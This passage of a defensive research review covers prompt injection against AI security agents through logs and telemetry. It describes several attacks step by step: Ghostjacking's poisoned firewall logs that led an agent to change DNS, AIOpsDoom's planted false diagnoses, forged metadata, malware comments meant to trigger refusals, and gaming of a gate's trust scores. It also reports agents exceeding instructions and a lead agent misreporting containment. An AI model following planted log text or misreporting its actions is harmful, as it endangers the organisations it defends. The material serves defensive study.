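Cloud companies sell filters that scan a model's input for injections. Shah ran several on the hostile logs. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 texts and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught 1 and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return, so it couldn't detect any of the texts.

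According to Shah, these filters did detect the same texts without the surrounding log format. The proposed explanation is that developers train the filters on blatant phrases, while timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted command look like routine operations. In reply to Shah's report, Google said that bypasses of safety guardrails in its AI products fall outside its reward programme.

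A filter can do better if its task is to distinguish logs that describe an attack from logs that contain directives. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) gave a language model this task in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. The check caught 94.5% of 200 hostile entries, while the same underlying model without it caught 25%. The check wrongly blocked 1 of 1,000 harmless log lines.

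That doesn't contradict Shah's result, because the hostile entries in Shah's test were much easier to spot. They all derived from public collections of jailbreak prompts, which are mostly attempts to get harmful content from a model and look out of place in any log. LogJack's invented repair instructions look as if they belong there. The check also raised the median processing time from 0.3 to 14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine. That delay is acceptable in an investigation that takes minutes, but probably too long for a response meant to stop ransomware.

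### Ghostjacking

On 9 August 2026, the Israeli company Tenet showed at DEF CON how a firewall's record of a blocked request could lead an agent to give away a company's domain. Tenet sells protection against misbehaving agents, and the evidence is press coverage of its own laboratory demonstrations.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the main demonstration. The attacker sends a request whose user-agent field contains text resembling a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find the company. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request but logs the field. When an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked events, the agent changes the records to fix the supposed fault and reports the issue as resolved. The company's web and email traffic can then go to the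 attacker.

According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet says that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media identifies the model as Sonnet 4.6, which never ran a planted command in LogJack. The two results are compatible because Shah tried a fixed set of texts and required an exact match, whereas Tenet needed only one text that produced a harmful change and could revise its wording until it found one. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, but even a 56% success rate would be ruinous for the domain's owner.

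Tenet also used one AI session to write an attack for another, in what it calls a controlled lab test. Each refusal revealed something about the wording the target would accept. An outsider normally can't see an agent's refusals on a live system, but can buy the same product and test attacks on it.

In two further demonstrations, the attacker doesn't need a blocked request. Websites often expose keys that let a browser send error reports to the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry, and Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. An attacker can use such a key to file a false error report that recommends a false repair, and an agent that reads the report may install a malicious package. In the Sentry case, Sentry's own agent, Seer, adopted the repair as its finding and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted the attacker's text because it came from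 Seer.

The number of exposed organisations is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This claim appears to be based on the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), which include customers whether or not their agents can both read the logs and change the settings. Tenet identified at least 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare configuration.

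Tenet reported the attacks to the three services in June and said the services had fixed what they could. The remaining problem comes from what the agent can do after reading a log, rather than from a bug in any of the services. Cloudflare has good reason to record a blocked request accurately, and the record causes harm only when the agent that reads it can also change DNS.

### Malware that addresses the AI analyst

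Criminals and state-backed groups have already begun to write text intended for AI systems to read. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight*, published in June 2026, analyses a backdoor for Apple computers that it links with high confidence to North Korean activity. The backdoor contains 38 false system messages about expired access tokens, exhausted memory, full disks and failed operations. Markers around these messages imitate those that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file it is examining.

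Most injections in logs are meant to produce a favourable verdict. The Gaslight messages are instead meant to make the agent's session appear broken, so that the agent stops early or refuses to continue. SentinelLABS examined the program's code but didn't test whether the messages work on any agent.

ESET, a Slovak security company, found a simpler version in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script is a request for help building a nuclear weapon. Comments don't affect how the script runs, but a model that reads the file may refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker and infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 has previously passed targets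 on to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET lists related cases from attacks on software packages. One package contained instructions for the analysing model to report it as clean. Another repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before the malicious code appeared. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), text like this at the start of a file threatens tools that feed the beginning of the file to a model without clearly isolating it as untrusted data.

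These files are better evidence of attackers' intentions than the laboratory work is, because the attackers wrote them for their own operations. They provide little evidence of whether the comments work, since adding one takes almost no effort and an attacker might do it without knowing whether it helps.

The damage depends on what the defender's software does when the model gives no answer. If it lets the file through, the attacker only has to provoke a refusal. ESET recommends further checks when an answer is missing, and a refusal is a useful warning because ordinary scripts rarely contain requests for help with nuclear weapons. But if the software automatically quarantined every such file, an attacker could get a legitimate script quarantined by adding the same comment to it. A second scanner that doesn't use a language model could avoid both problems, as long as it can recognise the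 malware.

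## Keeping evidence separate from instructions

Most protections against planted text try to stop a model from treating data as a command. An intruder can get around them by planting false evidence instead, such as a wrong explanation of a fault and a harmful repair for it. The agent then causes damage while doing the job its operator gave it.

### A false diagnosis in the logs

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that keep online services running. Like the agents in Shah's LogJack tests, these agents diagnose faults rather than investigate intrusions, but the researchers expect the attack to work on SOC agents too.

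Their attack tool, AIOpsDoom, needs no inside knowledge of the target:

1. A crawler lists the pages and forms on the public website.
2. A second program sends requests with the planted text in every field it can change, and asks for pages and users that don't exist. The resulting errors put the text into the logs.
3. The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the planted text while looking for the cause of the errors.

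The text gives a cause and a repair. One version attributed missing-page errors to a web server that didn't support the current encryption version, and recommended upgrading the server from a software source that the attacker controls. An experienced engineer would probably doubt this, because if a server and browser can't establish encryption, the connection fails before the server can report a missing page.

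The experiments covered two demonstration services, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, with five runs of each combination. The agent recommended the attacker's repair in 107 of 120 runs (89.2%). Ordinary injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, never worked, even in a setup where every false diagnosis had succeeded. In almost half of these attempts, the agent recognised the telemetry as malicious.

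GPT-4o recommended the attacker's repair in 97% of runs and the newer GPT-4.1 in 82%, so later models may resist the attack better. The test ended at the recommendation, which a second language model compared with the attacker's goal. A person or another agent would still have to carry out the repair. But agents often added correct details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, and these make a false diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer.

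Pasquini and colleagues also ran three injection filters on every line the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the planted texts, much as commercial filters missed Shah's. DataSentinel, a research filter trained against simulated adaptive attackers, caught 15%, and none of the three filters flagged a clean line.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

AIOpsShield, the defence from the same study, uses the fixed structure of telemetry. Software writes most log lines from templates, so in a failed-login message, for example, only the time, user name and address change.

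Before deployment, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and request generator with a harmless marker word instead of the planted text. An outsider can write to any field where the marker then appears. A language model derives a pattern that finds such fields in each kind of log line. During operation, software replaces each field's contents with a label such as "User#12" before passing the line to the agent. The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still detect that 500 failures involve the same user name.

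With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. If the setup has covered a field correctly, the attacker's text in that field never reaches the model, so its wording doesn't matter. However, the experiment only weakly tests whether the setup finds every field, because the same tool searched for the fields and delivered the attacks. AIOpsShield replaces text only in lines that match a known template, so an update that rewords a log message could expose a field until the defender repeats the setup.

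AIOpsShield had little effect on normal work. When there was no attack, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. Those runs covered 12 tasks, and the agent failed five of them every time in both conditions, so only the other seven could show a drop in performance. All 12 tasks involved a wrong network port or a missing database user, which an agent can diagnose without reading anything a customer typed.

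Security investigators often need the text that AIOpsShield removes. An attempt to inject commands into a database is visible mainly in the request itself, and all the text of a phishing email comes from an outsider. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' unprotected runs, the agent recognised an attack partly from nonsensical page addresses, which AIOpsShield would have replaced with labels. A SOC could let a conventional detector inspect the raw text and pass the agent only a category, such as "database attack", but the agent would then miss whatever the detector missed.

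AIOpsShield restores the original text in the agent's final report so that a person can read it. Pasquini and colleagues warn that defenders must switch this off if a second agent reads the report, or the planted text will reach that agent.

### Marking data and training models to ignore commands in it

If the model has to read untrusted text, the easiest protection is to mark where that text begins and ends. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) credits one such method, spotlighting, with improving the separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Marking removes almost no useful information, but it doesn't guarantee protection because, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, untrusted text can imitate the trusted parts.

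Training can make the model more likely to respect the marks. *StruQ* (2024) puts the operator's prompt and the data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the prompt. In its experiments, this stopped a wide range of injections written by people and had little effect on ordinary performance. Attacks that a computer had optimised against the model became less successful, but the method did not stop them. SecAlign, a later method, trains the model to prefer answers that ignore a planted instruction over answers that follow it.

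Models have become much better at resisting crude injections. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 existing injection attacks on an agent that used GPT-5.2, a model that already had training of this kind, and only 0.2% succeeded. The attacks came from a public benchmark, so an attacker who tailors the text to the target would probably succeed more often.

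An agent that obeys its operator perfectly can still make a false diagnosis. The operator has told it to find the cause in the logs, and it is following that instruction even when it uses a false explanation in the logs as evidence.

### Planning before reading

Other designs limit what the model can do after it has read untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs, which all aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a harmful action, even if the input completely fools the model that reads it.

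Suppose an intruder wants the company's agent to take the payroll server offline. Using the public login page, they plant a log entry claiming that malware on the server is causing the failed logins and that someone should isolate it. Four of the patterns would limit the damage as follows:

| Pattern | What the entry can't do | What it can still do | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
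| Action selector: the model turns the analyst's request into a ready-made action and never sees the results | Influence the model | Mislead a person who reads it | Investigate |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes the steps before reading any logs | Add a step, such as disabling an administrator's account | Supply the server's name if the plan includes isolating a machine | Change course after an unexpected finding |
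| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each entry and answers yes or no, and a program counts the answers | Affect how the models read other entries | Earn a "yes", or many if the intruder sends many entries | Connect clues from different entries |
| Dual model: one model plans and uses tools, while another reads the logs and has no tools | Reach the planning model | Determine the answer that the reading model returns | Plan freely around what the logs say |

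The fifth pattern has the model write a complete program before any data arrive. The sixth deletes the user's request from the context once it is no longer needed, which helps more against hostile users than against malicious text in logs.

How much useful work a fixed plan prevents depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to prevent little for an email assistant, because the sequence of actions rarely depends on what the emails say. In an investigation, however, each finding affects where to look next. A planner can write branches in advance for the likely findings, but someone or something has to foresee them, as with the older playbooks.

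A short plan isn't necessarily safe either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that may only find and move files. Planted text could still make it find confidential files and copy them to a public drive.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and program-writing patterns with a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. For the payroll server, the process would be roughly this:

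1. An analyst asks the agent to find the machine behind the failed logins and isolate it.
2. The planning model writes a short program for this in a restricted form of Python, without seeing any logs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the log entries and tags them as untrusted.
4. The reading model extracts a machine's name from the entries. The name inherits their tag.
5. Before isolating the machine, the software checks the name's tag against a policy and allows or refuses the action.

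The planted entry can't change the program, but the policy in step 5 determines whether it can get the server isolated. A policy that refuses every name from an untrusted source blocks the attack, but it also blocks many correct responses, because the name of a newly infected machine usually arrives in telemetry. If the policy accepts names from fields that only a sensor can write, the agent can do more, but an intruder who controls the sensor or causes it to report the wrong machine can still trigger an isolation.

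CaMeL works with models that the defender can't retrain, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes as an advantage for companies. The same paper warns that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to guarantee how information flows through a program. CaMeL's guarantee therefore covers only values that the software tracks correctly and actions that the policy controls.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. In a simulated SOC, their rules required the agent to confirm a machine and get human approval before isolating it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans they wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

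The safe plan in that test already contained the name of the machine to isolate, workstation-17. This suits an agent that carries out an analyst's decision, but it doesn't address the harder problem of choosing a machine from the logs.

Both systems also blocked 17 of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks that involved no attack. Another 22 failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user had asked. Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and think a stronger planner would reduce those failures. A stronger planner wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of blocked tasks.

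### Why a name in a log doesn't prove guilt

These designs can stop the agent from following a command in the planted entry, but they can't show whether the payroll server is infected. If the analyst asks the agent to isolate the infected machine and the reading model wrongly returns the payroll server's name, the agent follows the right plan but isolates the wrong machine. *SPA* (2026) describes the same problem with payments. Without any malicious instruction, an attacker can get the agent to follow the user's intended steps but send the money to an account the attacker chose.

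*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term judgment manipulation for data that sways a decision without taking the form of a command, and proposes that decisions depend only on content relevant to the task. This rule would exclude flattery or a claim of authority, but not a false report that the server is infected, because that report is relevant to the task.

A confirmation step helps only if it uses different evidence. If the agent searches the same logs, it will find the intruder's entry again. The server's running programs would be much better evidence, provided the intruder doesn't control the server or the tool that checks them. Separating data from instructions doesn't provide the probability that this particular machine is compromised, which the cost rule requires.

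### Forged metadata

A defender might therefore tell the agent to trust a machine's name only if a sensor reported it. This rule relies on metadata, the information software attaches to a record, such as who wrote it and when. Agent data injection, an attack that Choi and colleagues introduced in July 2026, makes the model misread untrusted text as trusted metadata.

Suppose each log record has a field for the reporting sensor, which software fills in, and a field for the attempted user name, which the person trying to log in fills in. An intruder types a user name that imitates the end of this record and the start of another, in which a sensor reports malware on the payroll server. Ordinary software still finds one record with a strange user name, but a language model may see two records, the second apparently from the sensor.

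Software usually labels quotation marks inside a field as ordinary text, which protects conventional programs from this attack. It doesn't reliably protect language models, because they don't follow a data format's rules exactly. The attack fooled six models in 31% to 43% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured records. When Choi and colleagues used dollar signs instead of quotation marks, the attack still fooled GPT-5.2 in 39% of cases.

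Researchers made three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) run a stranger's command by forging a comment from a project's maintainer. In another attack, the forged text imitated the result of a tool call, so the agents approved a code change they had never read. A SOC agent could be vulnerable to the same trick if a log entry imitated the result of a malware scan that never took place.

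To compare defences, Choi and colleagues ran 108 forged-data attacks on a GPT-5.2 agent that handled simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Filter on the input (Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan, then execute (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% |
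| Dual model (CaMeL without a policy) | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal tracking | 23.1% |
| Limits on tools and their inputs (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

The dual-model design halved the success rate but didn't prevent the attack, because the forged records still fooled the reading model. CaMeL's normal tracking should have caught more of these cases, but Choi and colleagues found a bug that removed the untrusted tag when the reading model extracted a value. They reported it to CaMeL's developers.

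Strict tracking also tags values that untrusted data influenced indirectly, for example by deciding which branch of the program ran. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. Some of the protection may come from the agent finishing less work. A SOC might accept the lower completion rate for isolating servers and use a less restrictive design for searching logs.

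Adding random codes to field names had little effect on ordinary work, and the agent still completed 83.3% of tasks. An outsider who doesn't know the code can't forge a field convincingly. But the agent could still include a forged record when it added up a whole list. In a security operations center, it might count a nonexistent machine among those reporting an infection.

In a separate test on JSON data, removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields reduced the attack's success rate to 3% or less. It also reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because it damaged web addresses and file paths, which investigators need. AIOpsShield would remove a forged record along with the rest of the field, if its pattern correctly finds where the field ends.

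A better way to isolate machines is to have ordinary software read the machine's name from the sensor's field and pass it directly to the tool, so the model never has to work out which field the name came from. A person who approves the action should see that field too. All three coding agents asked for approval before running commands, but their explanations repeated the forged claims, so a user who read only the explanation had little reason to refuse.

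## Limiting what the system may do automatically

An action gate is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates each action the model proposes. Because an attacker may already have fooled the model, the gate has to limit the damage without relying on the model's judgement or explanation.

The simplest gate restricts the model to a fixed list of actions. Koutidis and colleagues combined their injection check with a gate of this kind. Their list covers blocking an address, killing a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, and running a script prepared by the defender. The model selects an action and supplies only its target. Ordinary software checks the target's format, inserts it into a ready-made command and scans the result for anything that could add a second command.

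A test of the gate used 54 simulated alerts from three attacks. The model proposed 41 actions, and the system held all of them for approval. The model correctly proposed blocking the address of someone guessing passwords 36 times. It once proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field, which the format check would have rejected. In the third attack, an intruder was using a valid account, and the model proposed blocking the intruder's address four times but never proposed disabling the account.

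Koutidis and colleagues count that last error as contained because blocking an address is on the list of allowed actions. But the stolen account would still work from any other address. The list includes deleting files and disabling users, so an action can be on it and still be unsafe. An address for the wrong machine also passes a format check if it is written correctly.

A strict gate can also stop a correct response. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) accepts an action only if the agent's final answer contains a structured report with the required fields and requests an action on the list. The agents contained 13 of 18 simulated attacks, blocking the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after the investigation began. In four others, the final answer had no valid report, so the software did nothing, and each time the attacker infected seven machines and took four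 files. One of those agents had written eight reports earlier but left the report out of its final answer. The software should not guess what an agent meant, but it should at least alert an analyst when it rejects an answer.

### One isolation request through Agent-Lock

In February 2026, Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, presented Agent-Lock, a gate that compares each request with the organisation's own records. Suppose an agent wants to isolate a payroll clerk's laptop because it keeps contacting a suspected attacker's server. The request goes through these steps:

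1. Before the agent reads the log, software removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction in fields that outsiders can write, and tags each field with its source.
2. The agent submits a typed action, which is a form with fixed fields. It names the action, the target, the reason, the risk level, the supporting evidence and a way to undo the action. The evidence entry cites a sensor and a log record.
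3. The gate looks up the laptop in the asset records, which rank machines from Tier 0, the most critical, to Tier 3. It also checks the change records for approved maintenance, and requires the evidence to come from a source with a high enough trust score.
4. It checks the autonomy budget, a limit on how many disruptive actions the agent may take against machines and accounts in a given period.
5. It works out whether the SOC could still reach the log collectors and sign-in servers after the isolation.
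6. It allows the action, blocks it or pages a person.

These checks took 54 milliseconds on average, which is negligible next to the two to five seconds that GPT-4 needed to answer.

The reachability check has to consider earlier actions too. If a company has two log collectors, isolating either one leaves the other working, but isolating both leaves the SOC without logs. The gate should refuse the second request even if it would have allowed the same request an hour earlier. An attacker could exploit this by planting evidence against the healthy collector first. Once the agent has isolated that collector, the gate will refuse to isolate the one the attacker controls.

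Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents and ran each one five times. Twenty incidents were real threats, 15 were unusual but harmless, and 15 were adversarial. Ten of the adversarial incidents contained injections, and the other five contained spoofed logs that implicated the company's own machines.

| Outcome | No gate | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out against a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
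| Wrong action in a harmless case | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong action in an adversarial case | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The gate stopped every wrong action but lowered the rate of successful responses by four percentage points. The 22% corresponds to about 17 of 75 runs, and 15 invented cases aren't enough to establish that the true rate of wrong actions with the gate is close to zero. The test covered only the plan-level stage (the typed action and the checks against records and source trust), not the log cleaning, the budget or the reachability check.

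One of Addington's results is hard to reconcile with the table. With the source-trust check switched off, eight of the ten injections succeeded. Those eight would be more than half of the adversarial cases, yet the agent with no gate failed in only 22% of adversarial runs. Removing one check shouldn't make a gate worse than none, so the two experiments probably had different criteria for success. The table still supports Addington's conclusion that checking the format isn't enough.

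### What the guarantee depends on

Addington proves that a manipulated log can't make the agent disrupt a Tier 0 machine. The gate blocks every disruptive action against these machines. An attacker who changes the log may change what the agent proposes, but can't change the target's tier.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls only one log record per decision, but it doesn't need to. The rule is based only on the kind of action and the target's tier, so it would hold even if the attacker had written every log. This makes it much stronger than any protection that depends on how a model processes text.

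The guarantee depends on correct asset records and a complete list of disruptive actions. Agent-Lock copies the records every hour and caches each tier for up to 60 minutes, so a server that has just been moved to Tier 0 could go unprotected for almost two hours. Addington's examples of disruptive actions are isolating or shutting down a machine, revoking a user and changing access rules. A list that omits blocking an address at a firewall would leave a gap, because blocking a sign-in server's address could do as much harm as isolating the server.

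A machine that can't be isolated automatically can shelter an intruder. Agent-Lock also treats any machine missing from the asset records as Tier 0. This prevents the agent from isolating an important server that somebody forgot to register, but also a device that the intruder has plugged in. In the published procedure, a blocked request only produces a log entry and an error message for the agent. It would be safer to page a person whenever the agent tries to isolate a Tier 0 or unknown machine.

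For less critical machines, the gate relies on evidence. That could prevent many of the hasty actions that Barnes (2026) reports in *OpenSec*.

But Addington's sample rule takes the name of the evidence source from the form the agent filled in. A fooled agent could name a trusted sensor that never reported anything. The gate should itself fetch the cited record and check that it exists, that the sensor wrote it, and that it concerns the machine in the request.

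Agent-Lock learns how far to trust each source. If t is the current trust and η is the update rate, the new trust is

(1 − η) × t + η after a good outcome, and (1 − η) × t after a bad one

An outcome is good if, for example, later investigation confirms the evidence. Suppose a source's trust starts at 0.5, η is 0.1, and the gate requires 0.8. After n good outcomes in a row, trust is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.785 after eight good outcomes and 0.806 after nine, so the source passes the gate after the ninth.

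An attacker can produce those nine outcomes by renting nine cheap addresses, attacking the company from each, and letting the source report them correctly. The tenth report then falsely names the payroll server. When the defender discovers the mistake, trust in the source falls only to about 0.73, and three more true reports bring it back to 0.8. By sending four true reports for every false one, the attacker could keep getting false reports accepted, because trust would be about 0.84 each time a false one arrived.

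Addington proves that these updates can't weaken the Tier 0 rule, and that bad outcomes can only reduce the set of actions the gate allows. But good outcomes enlarge that set, and an attacker can supply them. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a value accepted without independent corroboration influences later trust decisions. It proposes a quarantine period in which the system collects several observations before relying on the value. That would slow the attacker, but someone willing to sacrifice nine addresses can probably wait. A fixed ceiling on trust would work better for fields that outsiders can write, together with a rule that correct reports about low-impact actions don't count towards high-impact ones.

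### Requiring a trusted source for every argument

Xuan Dong Nguyen proposes a stricter rule, called provenance-bound actuator gating. Every argument of a privileged action must come from a trusted field that ordinary software has parsed and tagged with its origin. The gate rejects an address that appears only in the model's reasoning or in free text. If an intruder types "block 10.0.0.1" into a user-name box, the agent may repeat the address, but the firewall never receives the command because the address did not come from a trusted field.

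Nguyen tested this on a working detection and response system whose model could change firewall rules. Without the defence, planted log text led to a harmful action in three of eight scenarios, including one in which the system blocked its own network gateway. With the full defence, it led to none. Eight scenarios with one model and one deployment are weak evidence for a success rate. The test is more valuable as a demonstration, because the harmful command reached a real firewall, whereas most earlier tests stopped at a wrong verdict or recommendation.

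Acting on a value can be harmful even when it comes from a trusted field. If everyone in an office reaches the payroll server through one gateway, the server's log correctly gives the gateway's address as the source of an attack from that office. The gate would then let the agent block the gateway, cutting off everyone in the office from the server. A separate list of addresses that the agent may never block would prevent this.

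The tags also have to be correct. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tests a gate that hides high-risk tools unless the recorded state authorises their use. No injections succeeded while that record was accurate. When injections could forge the authorisation, 25% succeeded, the same rate as for a filter that ignored risk. *Conflux* (2026), which proves a similar guarantee for another system, calls accurate provenance its most contestable assumption.

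The gate needs a default for values whose origin is unclear. The gate in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) blocks any consequential action if it can't identify where the instruction came from, if a permission has expired, or if the action is of an unknown kind. In a system that responds to attacks, this default can leave an attack uncontained, so the system should also report these blocked actions to an analyst.

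### Permissions, budgets and actions that expire

The limits on a model should be set in its permissions, because it may act even when instructed not to, as Llama 3.3 did in LogJack. Least privilege is the practice of giving each account only the access its job requires. Slankamenac applies this practice to agents in an IT-Online article, which says that an agent should run under an identity with no permission to delete anything if it should never delete infrastructure.

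A SOC agent's job may still require broad access, because an intrusion could happen anywhere. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent can do harm using only its user's legitimate permissions. An agent debugging one project could read another project's files, and the operating system would detect nothing unusual. Permissions should therefore be limited to what each task needs. For an alert about the clerk's laptop, software could issue a credential that lasts 30 minutes and can isolate only that laptop. An attacker who fools the agent during that investigation can't use the credential against the payroll server.

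The action should also be as narrow as the evidence allows. In one trial by Barbieri and colleagues, a web server sent both harmless monitoring data and malicious traffic to the same external address, but to different ports. The agent blocked only the port used by the malicious traffic, so monitoring continued, whereas blocking the whole address would have stopped monitoring too.

Rate limits restrict how much damage a fooled agent can do before somebody notices. Agent-Lock escalates when the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. That rule alone would allow three such actions a minute, or 180 an hour, so the system also needs a limit over a longer period.

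A limit on automatic actions works best when the actions expire. Suppose the system may isolate five laptops from the network in any hour. If each laptop stays isolated until a person restores it, an attacker who triggers false detections could disconnect 120 laptops in a day. If each isolation ends after an hour, no more than five laptops are disconnected at once. Renewing an isolation should require new evidence from another source, because otherwise the attacker could keep a laptop offline by repeating the same false report.

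An attacker can exploit both limits. They can use up the budget by triggering five false isolations just before the real attack. Requests beyond the budget should therefore go to a person, and the defender could reserve part of the budget for alerts from a separate sensor. An intruder can also stay quiet until the isolation expires after an hour and then resume, unless someone investigates while the laptop is offline.

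Some actions are harder to reverse than they look. Unblocking a domain doesn't recover an order that a customer couldn't place while it was blocked. Killing a process destroys whatever was in its memory, including evidence. If the responder disables the only account that can undo its actions, the rollback plan is useless. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that starts each response in a dry run, which records what would happen without changing anything, and prepares a rollback path before full execution. A dry run can reveal that a command would affect 500 machines instead of one, but not that the one machine was never compromised.

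Independent confirmation of an automatic action helps only if the confirming party can stop or correct the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent contained the wrong one of two network gateways. A second agent identified the right one and objected. The lead refused to change the target and told the second agent to record the conflict in its own report. The final record still listed the wrong gateway as contained.

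### From one domain to an administrator's account

The settings below are an illustration for a medium-sized company, and each organisation would need its own numbers.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Limits on automatic use | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside domain | Staff can't use one website | Expires after 24 hours; 20 a day; never a supplier on the protected list | Renewal |
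| Demand a new sign-in from one clerk | A minute's interruption | Three a day per clerk | More than three |
| Isolate one laptop | One person can't work | Expires after an hour; five an hour; evidence from a trusted sensor | Renewal, or a sixth laptop |
| Disable one clerk's account | The clerk loses access to everything | Expires after an hour; needs two independent sources | Renewal |
| Isolate the payroll server | Nobody gets paid on time | None | One analyst and the server's owner |
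| Disable an administrator | Defenders may lose the means to recover | None, though the system may demand a new sign-in | Two other administrators, with a working backup account |
| Delete a server | Permanent loss | The agent has no permission | The whole action |

Slankamenac recommends that managers decide which processes the company must not interrupt, and which can tolerate perhaps one or two per cent of automatic actions being wrong. The detector in the earlier base-rate example falls far short of that, since only 9% of its flags were correct. To make 98% of its actions correct, the system would need a second, independent signal about 500 times as common in attacks as in harmless events.

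Commercial products already offer some of these settings. According to Help Net Security, SentinelOne lets its customers choose where the AI acts alone and where it waits for approval, and they can override its actions afterwards.

### What human approval adds and costs

Approval helps when the reviewer can tell right actions from wrong ones and answers before the attacker has done much more damage. Let q be the probability that the proposed action is right. The reviewer approves a share a of the right actions and a share w of the wrong ones. C_false and C_miss are the losses from a wrong action and a missed attack, as before, and L is the damage done while the request waits. Compared with acting at once, asking for approval

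- saves (1 − q) × (1 − w) × C_false, by preventing wrong actions
- costs q × [L + (1 − a) × (C_miss − L)], through delay and wrongly refused actions

Suppose an agent proposes disabling an administrator's account and has a 50% chance of being right. A wrong action does 50 units of harm, a missed attack does 100, and waiting for approval during a real attack does 10. If analysts confirm 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, as Aljumaily and colleagues assumed, requiring approval prevents an average of 23.75 units of harm and adds 9.5. If a tired analyst approves 95% of everything, the delay remains, but approval prevents only 1.25 units of harm and adds 7.25.

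Analysts who must approve a system's actions may tire and approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission to run commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

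Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in its product. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, and a SOC analyst who gets three requests a week to isolate a server would probably read them more carefully than the testers did. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the classifier would block harmless commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes important changes to production systems.

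*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests that they were approving out of habit, although they might have learned that the agents were reliable.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could affect a reviewer who receives too many requests from a gate. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the gate and reviewer together missed 57% of dangerous actions when the gate sent every action to the reviewer, but 42% when it sent only 64% of them. Both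 rates are high because Turan chose difficult cases and the gate was poor at separating dangerous actions from safe ones.

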